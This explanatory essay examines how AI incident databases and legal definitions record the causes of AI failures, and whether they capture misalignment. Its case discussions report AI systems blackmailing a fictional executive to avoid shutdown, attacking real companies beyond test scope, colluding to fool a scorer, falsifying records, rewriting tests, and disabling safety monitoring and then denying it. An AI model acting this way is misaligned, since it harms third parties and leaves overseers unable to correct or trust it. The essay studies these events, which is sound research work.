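# How AI incident databases code the causes of failures, and whether they can record misalignment

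## AI incident databases, and the difference between malfunction and misalignment

An AI incident database is a public archive of events in which, according to a published source, an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a law firm filing a motion that contains invented citations, and a fraudster cloning the voice of someone's daughter. The people who keep these archives hope that developers, companies and regulators will learn from past harm and avoid repeating it. To do that, those groups need to know why an event happened as well as what harm it did, but causes are much harder to establish than harms. It is especially hard to record whether a system did harm because it was bad at its task or because it was good at something nobody wanted it to do.

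### Where the databases came from

Commercial aviation was one model for AI incident databases. An aviation accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident only raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes how the industry's database combines flight-log data with expert investigations of both the machinery and the people, and partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The paper's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number that anyone can cite and build on.

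The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020, according to its blog. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation funded by technology companies, launched it. According to the launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, the first entries came partly from informal lists that researchers and lawyers had been keeping on their own. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

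The AIID lacks some of what makes aviation's records useful. Aircraft accidents share a well-defined setting, as McGregor noted, but people can use AI anywhere, so no one could decide in advance what to record. The AIID also has no flight logs and sends no investigators. It relies on documents that others have published, mostly in the press. According to its current editorial manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

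The AIID has grown quickly. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents backed by more than 3,000 reports. By late November 2026 the incident numbers had reached at least 1836, judging by the database's *Large language model developers* page, though the live total will be a little lower because editors retire duplicates. Some of that growth reflects where the editors looked. The batch for May to July 2026 added 148 incident numbers, including a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributed to a deliberate search back through local news. Atherton warned readers not to take such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurs.

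Three other collections come up often:

- MIT's AI Incident Tracker does not gather events of its own. It takes records from the AIID, 1,600 of them according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and a language model labels each one by risk, cause and severity.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software finds events in news articles and labels them automatically. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards.
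- The AIAAIC Repository, an independent project, covers controversies as well as incidents, and takes in algorithms and automation as well as AI. An undated notice, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gave it more than 1,000 entries, which is best read as an old minimum.

The OECD monitor's total includes hazards, which the OECD defines as dangers that have not yet produced harm, so it does not show that the OECD has found ten times as much harm as the AIID. One entry, for example, is a Danish central bank warning about AI and financial stability. The AIID calls hazards "issues", records them separately from incidents, and applies its own tests for admitting them.

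### The layers of an AIID record

An AIID record has three layers, and different people are responsible for each.

The source reports form the bottom layer. They are news articles, court filings, company statements and sometimes social media posts, and editors preserve their original text. One incident may have many reports. Incident 3, which covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 when McGregor described it. McGregor thought the variety was useful because people disagreed about how far technology or human factors were to blame.

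The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. The editors write a short account of each incident, which appears above the reports. They give the incident a number, a date, a title and a description of about 500 characters, and they list who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. No field is set aside for the cause. The description normally mentions the mechanism, but only so far as the sources establish it, and Atherton and McGregor caution researchers that an incident title is not a finding of "legal liability or technical causation".

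The third layer consists of labels from taxonomies, which are sets of fields and permitted values for classifying incidents. McGregor designed the database so that each outside team manages its own taxonomy and need not agree with any other team, which avoided negotiating one universal scheme. The *List of taxonomies* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) now shows three. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, and deals mainly with harm. The second, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), deals with technical causes. The third applies the risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to the same page, the contributors are responsible for their taxonomies, and the AIID is not.

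So if a record includes a classified cause, it is almost always in this top layer, where coverage is also patchy. Of the 750-odd incidents that Paeth and colleagues reviewed, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, or between 25% and 30% each. People assigned those labels. The MIT tracker covers far more incidents because it uses a language model as its coder (the person or program that assigns the labels). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) attributes this choice to the growing volume of reports, which makes careful human review increasingly impractical. Human and model coders both work from what a journalist or litigant chose to write down. Paeth and colleagues concluded that this kind of reporting unavoidably leaves some uncertainty, including about causes.

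### Four kinds of cause

A capability failure happens when a system cannot reliably do its intended task in the conditions it encounters. In March 2026, a delivery robot that was supposed to avoid obstacles reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Explaining the crash doesn't require a theory of the robot's goals.

A specification error is a mistake in what the makers asked for. The system does what they built or rewarded it to do, but that turns out to be wrong. If a benefits office sets its fraud-screening software to flag every claim filed from abroad, the software will flag honest travellers, and an engineer who inspects it will find nothing broken.

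Misuse is the use of a system by someone who intends harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a deepfake used in a scam, which can count as misuse even if the generator worked as designed.

Misalignment is competent behaviour directed at something other than what the designers or users wanted. It overlaps with specification error but is not the same. Developers train many modern systems partly by reward, which means scoring a system's behaviour and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. If the score measures the wrong thing, that specification error can produce a misaligned system. But a system can also become misaligned when the score is right, if it learns a different aim that happened to score equally well in training.

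Reward hacking and sycophancy are two kinds of misalignment. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to rewrite the tests. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth or their interests. It can arise when developers train on users' ratings and users rate replies that agree with them more highly. Both point to a training-level cause, meaning one in the data, reward or procedure that shaped the model rather than in how someone later used it.

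### Unintended and goal-directed

People often describe misalignment as AI doing something "unintended", which is also true of the robot's crash. The word tells us only whether the behaviour was what people wanted, so we need a second term for how the system behaved. Behaviour is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to suppose that the system selects actions because they bring about some outcome. For example, a person who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen by supposing that it plays to win. This doesn't assume that the program is conscious, and the supposition can fit a system more or less well. It is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, especially when circumstances change and the system finds another route to the same result.

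Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells, and recent AIID records supply a plausible example for each.

| | Harmful behaviour not goal-directed | Harmful behaviour goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone using the system intended the harm** | Scammers clone a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call (Incident 1505) | A language model drives a ransomware attack on a company's database (Incident 1578) |
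| **Nobody intended the harm** | A delivery robot fails to detect glass and hits a bus shelter (Incident 1567) | A model in a security test goes on attacking a real company (Incident 1627) |

The columns classify the harmful behaviour, not the whole machine. A delivery robot is, in a modest sense, trying to reach an address, but that doesn't explain why it hit the shelter. The rows count harm as intended if anyone steering the system wanted it, so misuse stays in the top row. The ransomware case belongs there because whoever ran the ransomware wanted the attack, even though the model's developer presumably did not.

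Misalignment belongs in the bottom right cell, but Incident 1627 shows how little may separate that cell from its neighbour. The AI company Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of its model Claude Opus 4.7 against a fictional target. According to the AI Incident Database summary, the model reached a real company whose domain name matched the fictional one, extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. These details describe a badly isolated test and a model following its instructions. But according to the next part of the summary, the model continued attacking across four runs after "recognizing that the target was likely real". The case for misalignment depends almost entirely on that sentence, and without it a coder would have good reason to file the event as a configuration mistake.

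If a cause field has only two values, intended and unintended, the bus shelter and the security test are both coded "unintended", and researchers cannot use the field to tell them apart. The problem is worse in the totals. If one year had 90 capability failures and 10 cases of misalignment, and the next had 60 and 40, the total would be 100 in both years, hiding a fourfold rise in misalignment. A field for goal-directedness alone would group Incident 1627 with ransomware that did what its operator wanted. Identifying misalignment therefore requires recording both intent and goal-directedness. The MIT taxonomy pairs a field for intent (intentional, unintentional or other) with one for the responsible entity (human, AI or other), but how far that helps depends on whose intent the coder takes the first field to mean.

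### Is misalignment just a kind of malfunction?

A safety engineer may think the distinction between malfunction and misalignment is overdrawn. A product that does what nobody wanted is broken, and knowing which way it broke doesn't help the person it injured. Talk of goals also invites coders to guess at the inner workings of software they have never examined. The AIID's manual is close to this view in practice. Atherton and McGregor offer three lenses for thinking about incidents (misuse, failure and security), with no separate lens for misalignment. They define failure as harmful behaviour "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", which covers everything in the bottom row of the table.

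The objection is fair as a point about words, since misalignment can be called a malfunction and a database could list it as a subtype. But a database with only the broader label would not separate two kinds of event that need different fixes and support different predictions. Better glass detection would address the bus shelter failure, but a more capable model in place of Claude Opus 4.7 might have broken into the real company faster. Other things equal, capability failures should become rarer as systems improve, while misaligned behaviour can become more damaging because the system is better at whatever it is doing.

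Merging them also makes it harder to tell which past events are alike. The AIID links a new event to an old one as a "variant" only if the two share a system, similar harms and substantially similar causative factors. A future event like the robot's crash will probably involve glass, but one like Incident 1627 could involve any task, not just hacking, in which a model has reason to stop and continues anyway.

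The engineer's worry about guesswork is harder to answer, because an incident's title can fit more than one cause. Incident 1569 concerns GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The model may have failed to recognise that the man was in crisis, or it may have learned that agreement pleases users and kept agreeing. The title fits both explanations, so a coder who chose one from the title alone would be guessing. The cause matters to whoever has to fix the model. Training it to recognise a crisis may be enough if it missed the signs, but if it had learned to agree, that training would leave in place the reward that taught it to do so.

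## Which events are recorded, and whether laboratory tests count

An editor has to admit an event to the database before anyone can code its cause. The admission rules are mostly about harm, so they tend to exclude experiments that hurt no one, even though some of the best-observed cases of AI systems doing what nobody wanted come from such experiments.

### The AIID's five questions

In version 2 of their manual, which dates from October 2026, Atherton and McGregor give the AIID's editors five questions to ask about a submission:

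1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events, rather than a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but the source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the system help to produce the harmful event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essentials, and the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without speculating.

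For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test, a standard test of causation in law. They ask whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, they exclude the event. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Suppose a company's AI project exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in its access controls. No AI component caused the leak, so the event is excluded. A voice-cloning scam passes the test even though fraud existed long before AI, because that particular call would have gone very differently without the cloned voice.

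This test is deliberately loose, and passing it indicates almost nothing about the kind of cause. The delivery robot in Chicago passes because it failed to detect the glass, and Claude Opus 4.7 passes because it attacked a real company. A deepfake generator that worked as designed also passes if a scammer used it, since in all three cases the harm would not have happened without the system.

### Near harm

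Atherton and McGregor define near harm as a case where a system helps create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but an external factor prevents it. That factor must be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard working as designed usually doesn't count. A robot's dangerous movement is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down. A voice-cloning scam can also qualify if a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money.

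The rule makes sense for machinery, since a robot that stops itself has worked in one respect. It suits misalignment less well, because an attempt to do harm is evidence about a system's aims regardless of what stops it. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete the log that records its mistakes. If a permission check blocks the deletion, an editor following the rule would normally leave the event out. If an engineer happens to notice and kills the process, the editor can record the event as near harm, provided that losing the log would have had serious consequences.

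How the rule applies also depends on where the editor draws the system's boundary. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows, so an employee who monitors the company's own model could be either part of the system or an external factor.

### What the AIID leaves out

The manual lists material that editors should normally exclude from the incident collection, including forecasts, routine downtime and general criticism of a product. Two of these exclusions directly affect laboratory work. The first covers benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that remain inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use. The second covers proof-of-concept security demonstrations, unless someone exploits the weakness and causes harm or there is credible near harm outside the demonstration.

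For example, if a lawyer's AI tool invents a case and the lawyer catches it in a private draft, the AIID treats the mistake as a product error or an issue, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files the draft in court. The tool made the same mistake for the same reason in both situations, so a count of incidents partly measures how often people check the output.

Editors can preserve excluded material as an issue report, but an issue report without an incident number lacks the part of the record that editors add. The exclusions are presumptions, so a source can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that meets the causal and harm tests.

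Some older records suggest a looser standard for tests of products already in public use. Incident 734, from June 2024, concerns an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page, the audit put 570 prompts to ten chatbots, and a third of the responses repeated Russian disinformation. The summary doesn't identify anyone who believed a false answer. An editor might still admit the incident because the chatbots were public and the false stories were already circulating, so ordinary users had probably received similar answers. We can't infer the same from an experiment set in an invented company.

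### The OECD, European and Californian definitions

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from hazards mainly by whether harm has actually occurred. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

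The AIID therefore counts a near miss, such as a narrowly avoided collision, as an incident, while the OECD's definitions classify it as a hazard. The OECD's hazard category is also much wider than near misses, because it requires only a plausible route to harm, not a real target that was almost harmed.

Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. There is no separate category for hazards alongside this definition. The definition is used for a legal duty to notify authorities, which helps explain why its threshold is higher than a public archive's.

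California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to covering misalignment itself. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury;
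- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. But the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

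Read literally, the exception for evaluations exempts only tests built to draw out deception, not everything that happens during testing. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary coding benchmark to switch off monitoring, the developer might well have to report it, provided the deception also met the condition about catastrophic risk. The AIID's rules would exclude the same event by default if its effects stayed inside the test.

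Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Few outsiders would see these reports, however, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary, but only of anonymised and aggregated information. The AIID relies on published sources, so it could miss the events that the deception clause covers.

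### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Two sets of experiments by Anthropic show how these rules affect evidence about misalignment. Anthropic described the first in a safety report when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but the researchers had limited its options to blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement.

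eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reports that the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic described one scenario in which a model reading company emails learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

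Other scenarios gave models a chance to leak information to competitors. Anthropic reported, in a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that models from every developer resorted to such behaviour in at least some cases when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment". Fortune (2025) reported that models allowed fictional people to die in an extreme scenario.

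The table shows how each scheme's definitions would treat the blackmail experiments.

| Category | What it requires | Do the experiments qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Harm or near harm | Normally no: the target was fictional and the behaviour stayed inside a test |
| AIID issue | A danger without a qualifying event | Yes |
| OECD incident | Actual harm | No |
| OECD hazard | A plausible route to harm | Yes |
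| EU serious incident | A listed harm or breach of rights obligations | No |
| California critical safety incident | Physical or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | No: the model threatened a fictional employee, in a test designed to give it that opportunity |

The existing records fit this reading. The AIID holds the HuffPost article as Report 5267, on a page that shows no incident number. It also holds, without an incident number, The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025), which covers laboratory tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. Atherton's roundups for April and May 2025 and for June and July list 145 new incident numbers in total, none for the blackmail experiments. Editors sometimes add old events much later, so the experiments could have been added after these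 roundups.

The OECD did create an entry for the earlier test of Opus 4, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), dated 27 May 2025. The entry combines that test with others in which an OpenAI model bypassed shutdown commands, and classifies them together as a hazard because no direct harm had occurred. But it also describes the models' "use and malfunction" in ignoring commands and threatening operators, which merges misalignment with malfunction. It lists psychological and reputational harm, with workers as the affected group, so anyone who searches the monitor by type of harm would need to filter out hazards to avoid counting the fictional engineer in the Opus 4 test as a real victim.

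The OECD has continued to record such experiments. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers blackmail, deception and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations.

### Should experiments count as incidents?

The main argument for including experiments is that researchers can observe causes far better in them than in the field. Anthropic chose what the model read, repeated the scenario many times and could change one detail while holding the rest fixed. A journalist investigating how GPT-4o came to reinforce a man's delusions has only the conversations that took place.

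The emails about the replacement's values show how useful this control is. If Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to preserve its values, a successor with the same values should have removed most of its reason for the threat. The rate fell only to 84%, and it could not have started above 100%, so the information about values lowered it by at most 16 percentage points. Protecting its values may have been part of the model's aim, but most of the threats must have another explanation, perhaps an aim of staying in operation or a response to how the scenario was written.

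The experiments also produced written reasoning. In the June study, models wrote that their actions raised ethical problems and went ahead anyway. This reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour, but it makes it harder to argue that the models failed to notice that blackmail was wrong.

On the other side, the situation was highly artificial. The researchers put a damaging secret next to a threat of replacement and removed the model's other options. A model that has learned from a lot of fiction might send the threat because the story seems to be heading there. A 96% rate in this scenario is very weak evidence of how often models blackmail people at work. Anthropic had seen no evidence of the behaviour in real deployments, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk*. Nobody was harmed either, so an editor who created an incident would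 have to enter a fictional executive as the harmed party.

Laboratory tests are also hard to count. Editors could count the June study as one incident, as 16 (one for each model), or as one for each successful blackmail attempt. Under any of these rules, a company that tested its models thoroughly and published the results would look more dangerous than one that did neither. The totals would also depend on the pace of research. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more kinds of failure in simulated work, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Recording these would have raised the count even if models' behaviour outside the laboratory had not changed.

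The counting problem seems a good enough reason not to give experiments incident numbers, but it doesn't justify recording them poorly. Airlines don't report simulator crashes as accidents, yet investigators can use a simulator to work out why a real aircraft crashed. An AI database could likewise keep experiments out of its totals and link them to real incidents they might help explain.

### When a test reaches the outside world

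A test can count as an incident if it affects real systems. During one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, and the AI Incident Database recorded this as Incident 1628.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* is a more borderline case. It concerns tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Many allegedly involved deceptive attempts to make real software developers accept malicious code. The editors included the incident even though the institute detected and contained the activity and the summary states that "no resulting real-world harm was identified".

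The incident probably qualified as near harm, though the record includes no justification. Atherton and McGregor count an attempted exploit as near harm if a real target was part of a credible chain of events leading to harm, and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented that harm. The developers were real, and the institute's containment could count as the outside intervention if one treats its staff as separate from the system they were testing. If the models had sent the same messages to simulated developers, the presumption against tests would have applied. California's deception clause covers deception of the company that trained the model, so tricking outside programmers wouldn't be enough by itself.

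The OECD also treats access to real systems differently from a simulated threat. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a malfunction, due to misconfigured test environments, that "directly caused" unauthorised access to real systems. That wording follows the definition of an incident, whereas the entry for the blackmail test relied on plausible future harm.

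Tests of this kind usually enter the incident collection because containment failed, which gives the coder a second possible cause, as with Incident 1627. According to Anthropic, the evaluators in its cases told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In the blackmail experiments, containment held and the researchers could vary the model's apparent reasons for acting, so those experiments are better evidence about motive. They harmed no one, so a researcher who downloads only the AIID's incidents is unlikely to find them.

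## Why press reports rarely show what in training caused a failure

A journalist can usually establish that a test environment was misconfigured, because the company will say so. It is much harder to find out why a model attacked a real system after reaching it, because the developer keeps most of the evidence and each retelling of the event leaves out some of what does become public.

### From the model's actions to a label

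An event normally goes through five stages before a researcher can count it by cause. The model does something, a user or company describes it, a journalist writes a story, an editor summarises the story for the database, and a coder assigns a label.

When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company (Incident 1627), it took more than 2,000 actions in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, and wrote out reasoning along the way. Anthropic's first public account, on 30 July 2026, covered this incident and two others, and included only a little of that reasoning. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* traces the model's internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, which is useful but concerns the companies more than the model. The AIID's editors then reduce the coverage to a short description, and a coder chooses a value such as "unintentional".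 Someone who downloads the labels can't tell whether the coder relied on a full log or a headline.

Reports based on a user's account start with less information, because users see what an agent did on their own computers but usually not the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and almost never anything about its training.

If an early account of a failure leaves something out, later writers and editors who rely on it can't restore what is missing. An editor may have ten news stories to compare, but if all ten rely on the same company post, their agreement is no further evidence of the cause.

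The first account may also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now also saw misalignment in the attacks. A coder who read the July account in August could reasonably have recorded a configuration mistake, and no new event would have prompted anyone to revisit the label.

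### Four explanations for one broken instruction

Suppose a company tells a coding agent not to change its live billing system. Six hours later the agent changes it, customers receive wrong invoices, and a newspaper reports that the agent acted against an instruction. At least four explanations fit the newspaper's report.

The agent may have lost the instruction. A language model works from the text in its context, and on long jobs the surrounding software condenses older text to make room, which can delete an instruction. Or the agent may have misread the instruction, perhaps mistaking the live system for a test copy. The company may have set the wrong permissions, so that an agent meant only to read the billing system could also write to it. Or training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits, so that the agent understood the instruction but carried on anyway.

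Only the explanation that attributes the failure to training describes misalignment. Losing or misreading the instruction is a capability failure. The permissions mistake explains why the agent could make the change but not why it tried to, so a full account also needs one of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence in the records | Rerun that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost the instruction | The full log shows that the instruction was missing from the model's context before the change | Put the instruction back; the agent should stop |
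| The agent misread the instruction | The agent's written reasoning treats the live system as a test copy | State plainly that the system is live; the agent should stop |
| The permissions were wrong | The access settings differ from what the company intended | Correct the settings and see whether the agent still attempts the change |
| Training rewarded finishing over obeying | The reasoning acknowledges the limit, and training records show high scores for runs that broke limits | Train a copy without those rewards; it should obey more often |

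None of this evidence is conclusive alone. A model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced its actions, so an investigator needs to check it against reruns. The investigator also needs to repeat the reruns, because the same model can act differently from the same starting point.

### What reporters can find out

News reports seldom contain any of the evidence in the table. A user might publish part of a log, but a proper rerun requires the same model, tools and text, and the training records belong to the developer. Developers restrict access to this material even for people they invite in, so outside reporters can expect to see less. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did the research for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* inside OpenAI, but the company allowed them only thirty direct excerpts from its models' raw reasoning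 and redacted some details of how it had trained the main model.

Reporters are much better at identifying immediate causes, which lie in how people set up, supervised or used the system. TechSpot, for example, reports that Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards included in public versions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points to a monitoring failure by reporting that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

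A coder can record causes like these with reasonable confidence, but they don't rule out a cause in training. Anthropic called the configuration error the "proximate cause" of its incidents and said the error exposed a second failure, the models' misaligned behaviour. A record that mentions only the configuration error is accurate but leaves out the second failure.

### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

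In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent was told to break into a target program using one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. With a great deal of help from AI models, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

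Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored, though an outsider would probably guess that they wanted to steal the answers. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. Nobody could have inferred this motive from the attack or the real scoring rules, because it depended on a false belief that appeared only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

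The investigators were less sure how common each motive was. They had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Many sought both. When the model chose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators warned that they had not had time to inspect the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate.

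The investigators also relied for their labels mainly on a compromised source, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, although every falsification the investigators found was a small test.

There is stronger evidence that the agents did not lose or misread the instruction. They discussed the rule about the specified weakness at length. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

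That suggests a motive, but not what in training produced it. Perhaps OpenAI had rewarded models for passing tests by any means. One researcher suggested instead that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in. The investigators could not test either idea. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun it.

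### Anthropic's tests on its own models

Anthropic was able to rerun its models from chosen points in the transcripts with one detail changed. But it was investigating itself, and it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

The reruns of Incident 1627 suggest that Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed that it had permission. The AIID's summary describes the model as recognising that its target was likely real, which makes it sound as if the model knew it was doing wrong. In unmodified reruns, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, and Anthropic judged it reckless. Its mistaken belief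 that it had permission therefore explains part of the attack, and its indifference to the possible harm helps explain why it didn't correct that belief.

Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, responded differently. At the point where it was about to commit to that plan, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real raised the share of reruns in which it said they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger evidence. An honest mistake is harder to believe because the evidence didn't make the model less likely to go ahead. But telling it outright that it was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, so a mistaken belief may still have played some part.

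Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction can therefore still be in the log but have much less effect on the model, which makes the distinction between losing an instruction and disregarding it less clear.

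A single event may also reveal little about how a model usually behaves. An internal research model stopped attacking a third party when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. A news story reporting that the model stopped would be true but misleading.

Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's "biased reasoning", its tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, but found no definitive root cause. An automated check flagged mild forms of this reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, which is evidence against the simple explanation that training kept rewarding it.

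Anthropic did find a likely contributor in how it trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions and released the one without certain exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, partly because employees found that version more usable. In a later experiment, a copy trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. A reporter could have described the attack in full without learning about that decision.

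### A case that OpenAI could not explain

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, and that one of them later denied it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that the agents were working on two coding tasks at the time and that the company had no satisfying explanation for what they did. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also described the reason as unknown.

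The agents may have been trying to escape oversight, treated the alerts as an obstacle to finishing their work, or misunderstood what they were allowed to change. The denial could have been deliberate, or the agent could have lost the record of its earlier action. OpenAI can test these possibilities far better than any journalist can, and it still had no answer. A coder who has only the news coverage should record the training-level cause as unknown.

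### Inferring causes from similar cases

Experts may not always need a full investigation. Just as a doctor can often diagnose a common illness from a few symptoms, an AI researcher who has seen many agents cheat may recognise the pattern in a news story. The GMF taxonomy uses similar incidents in this way.

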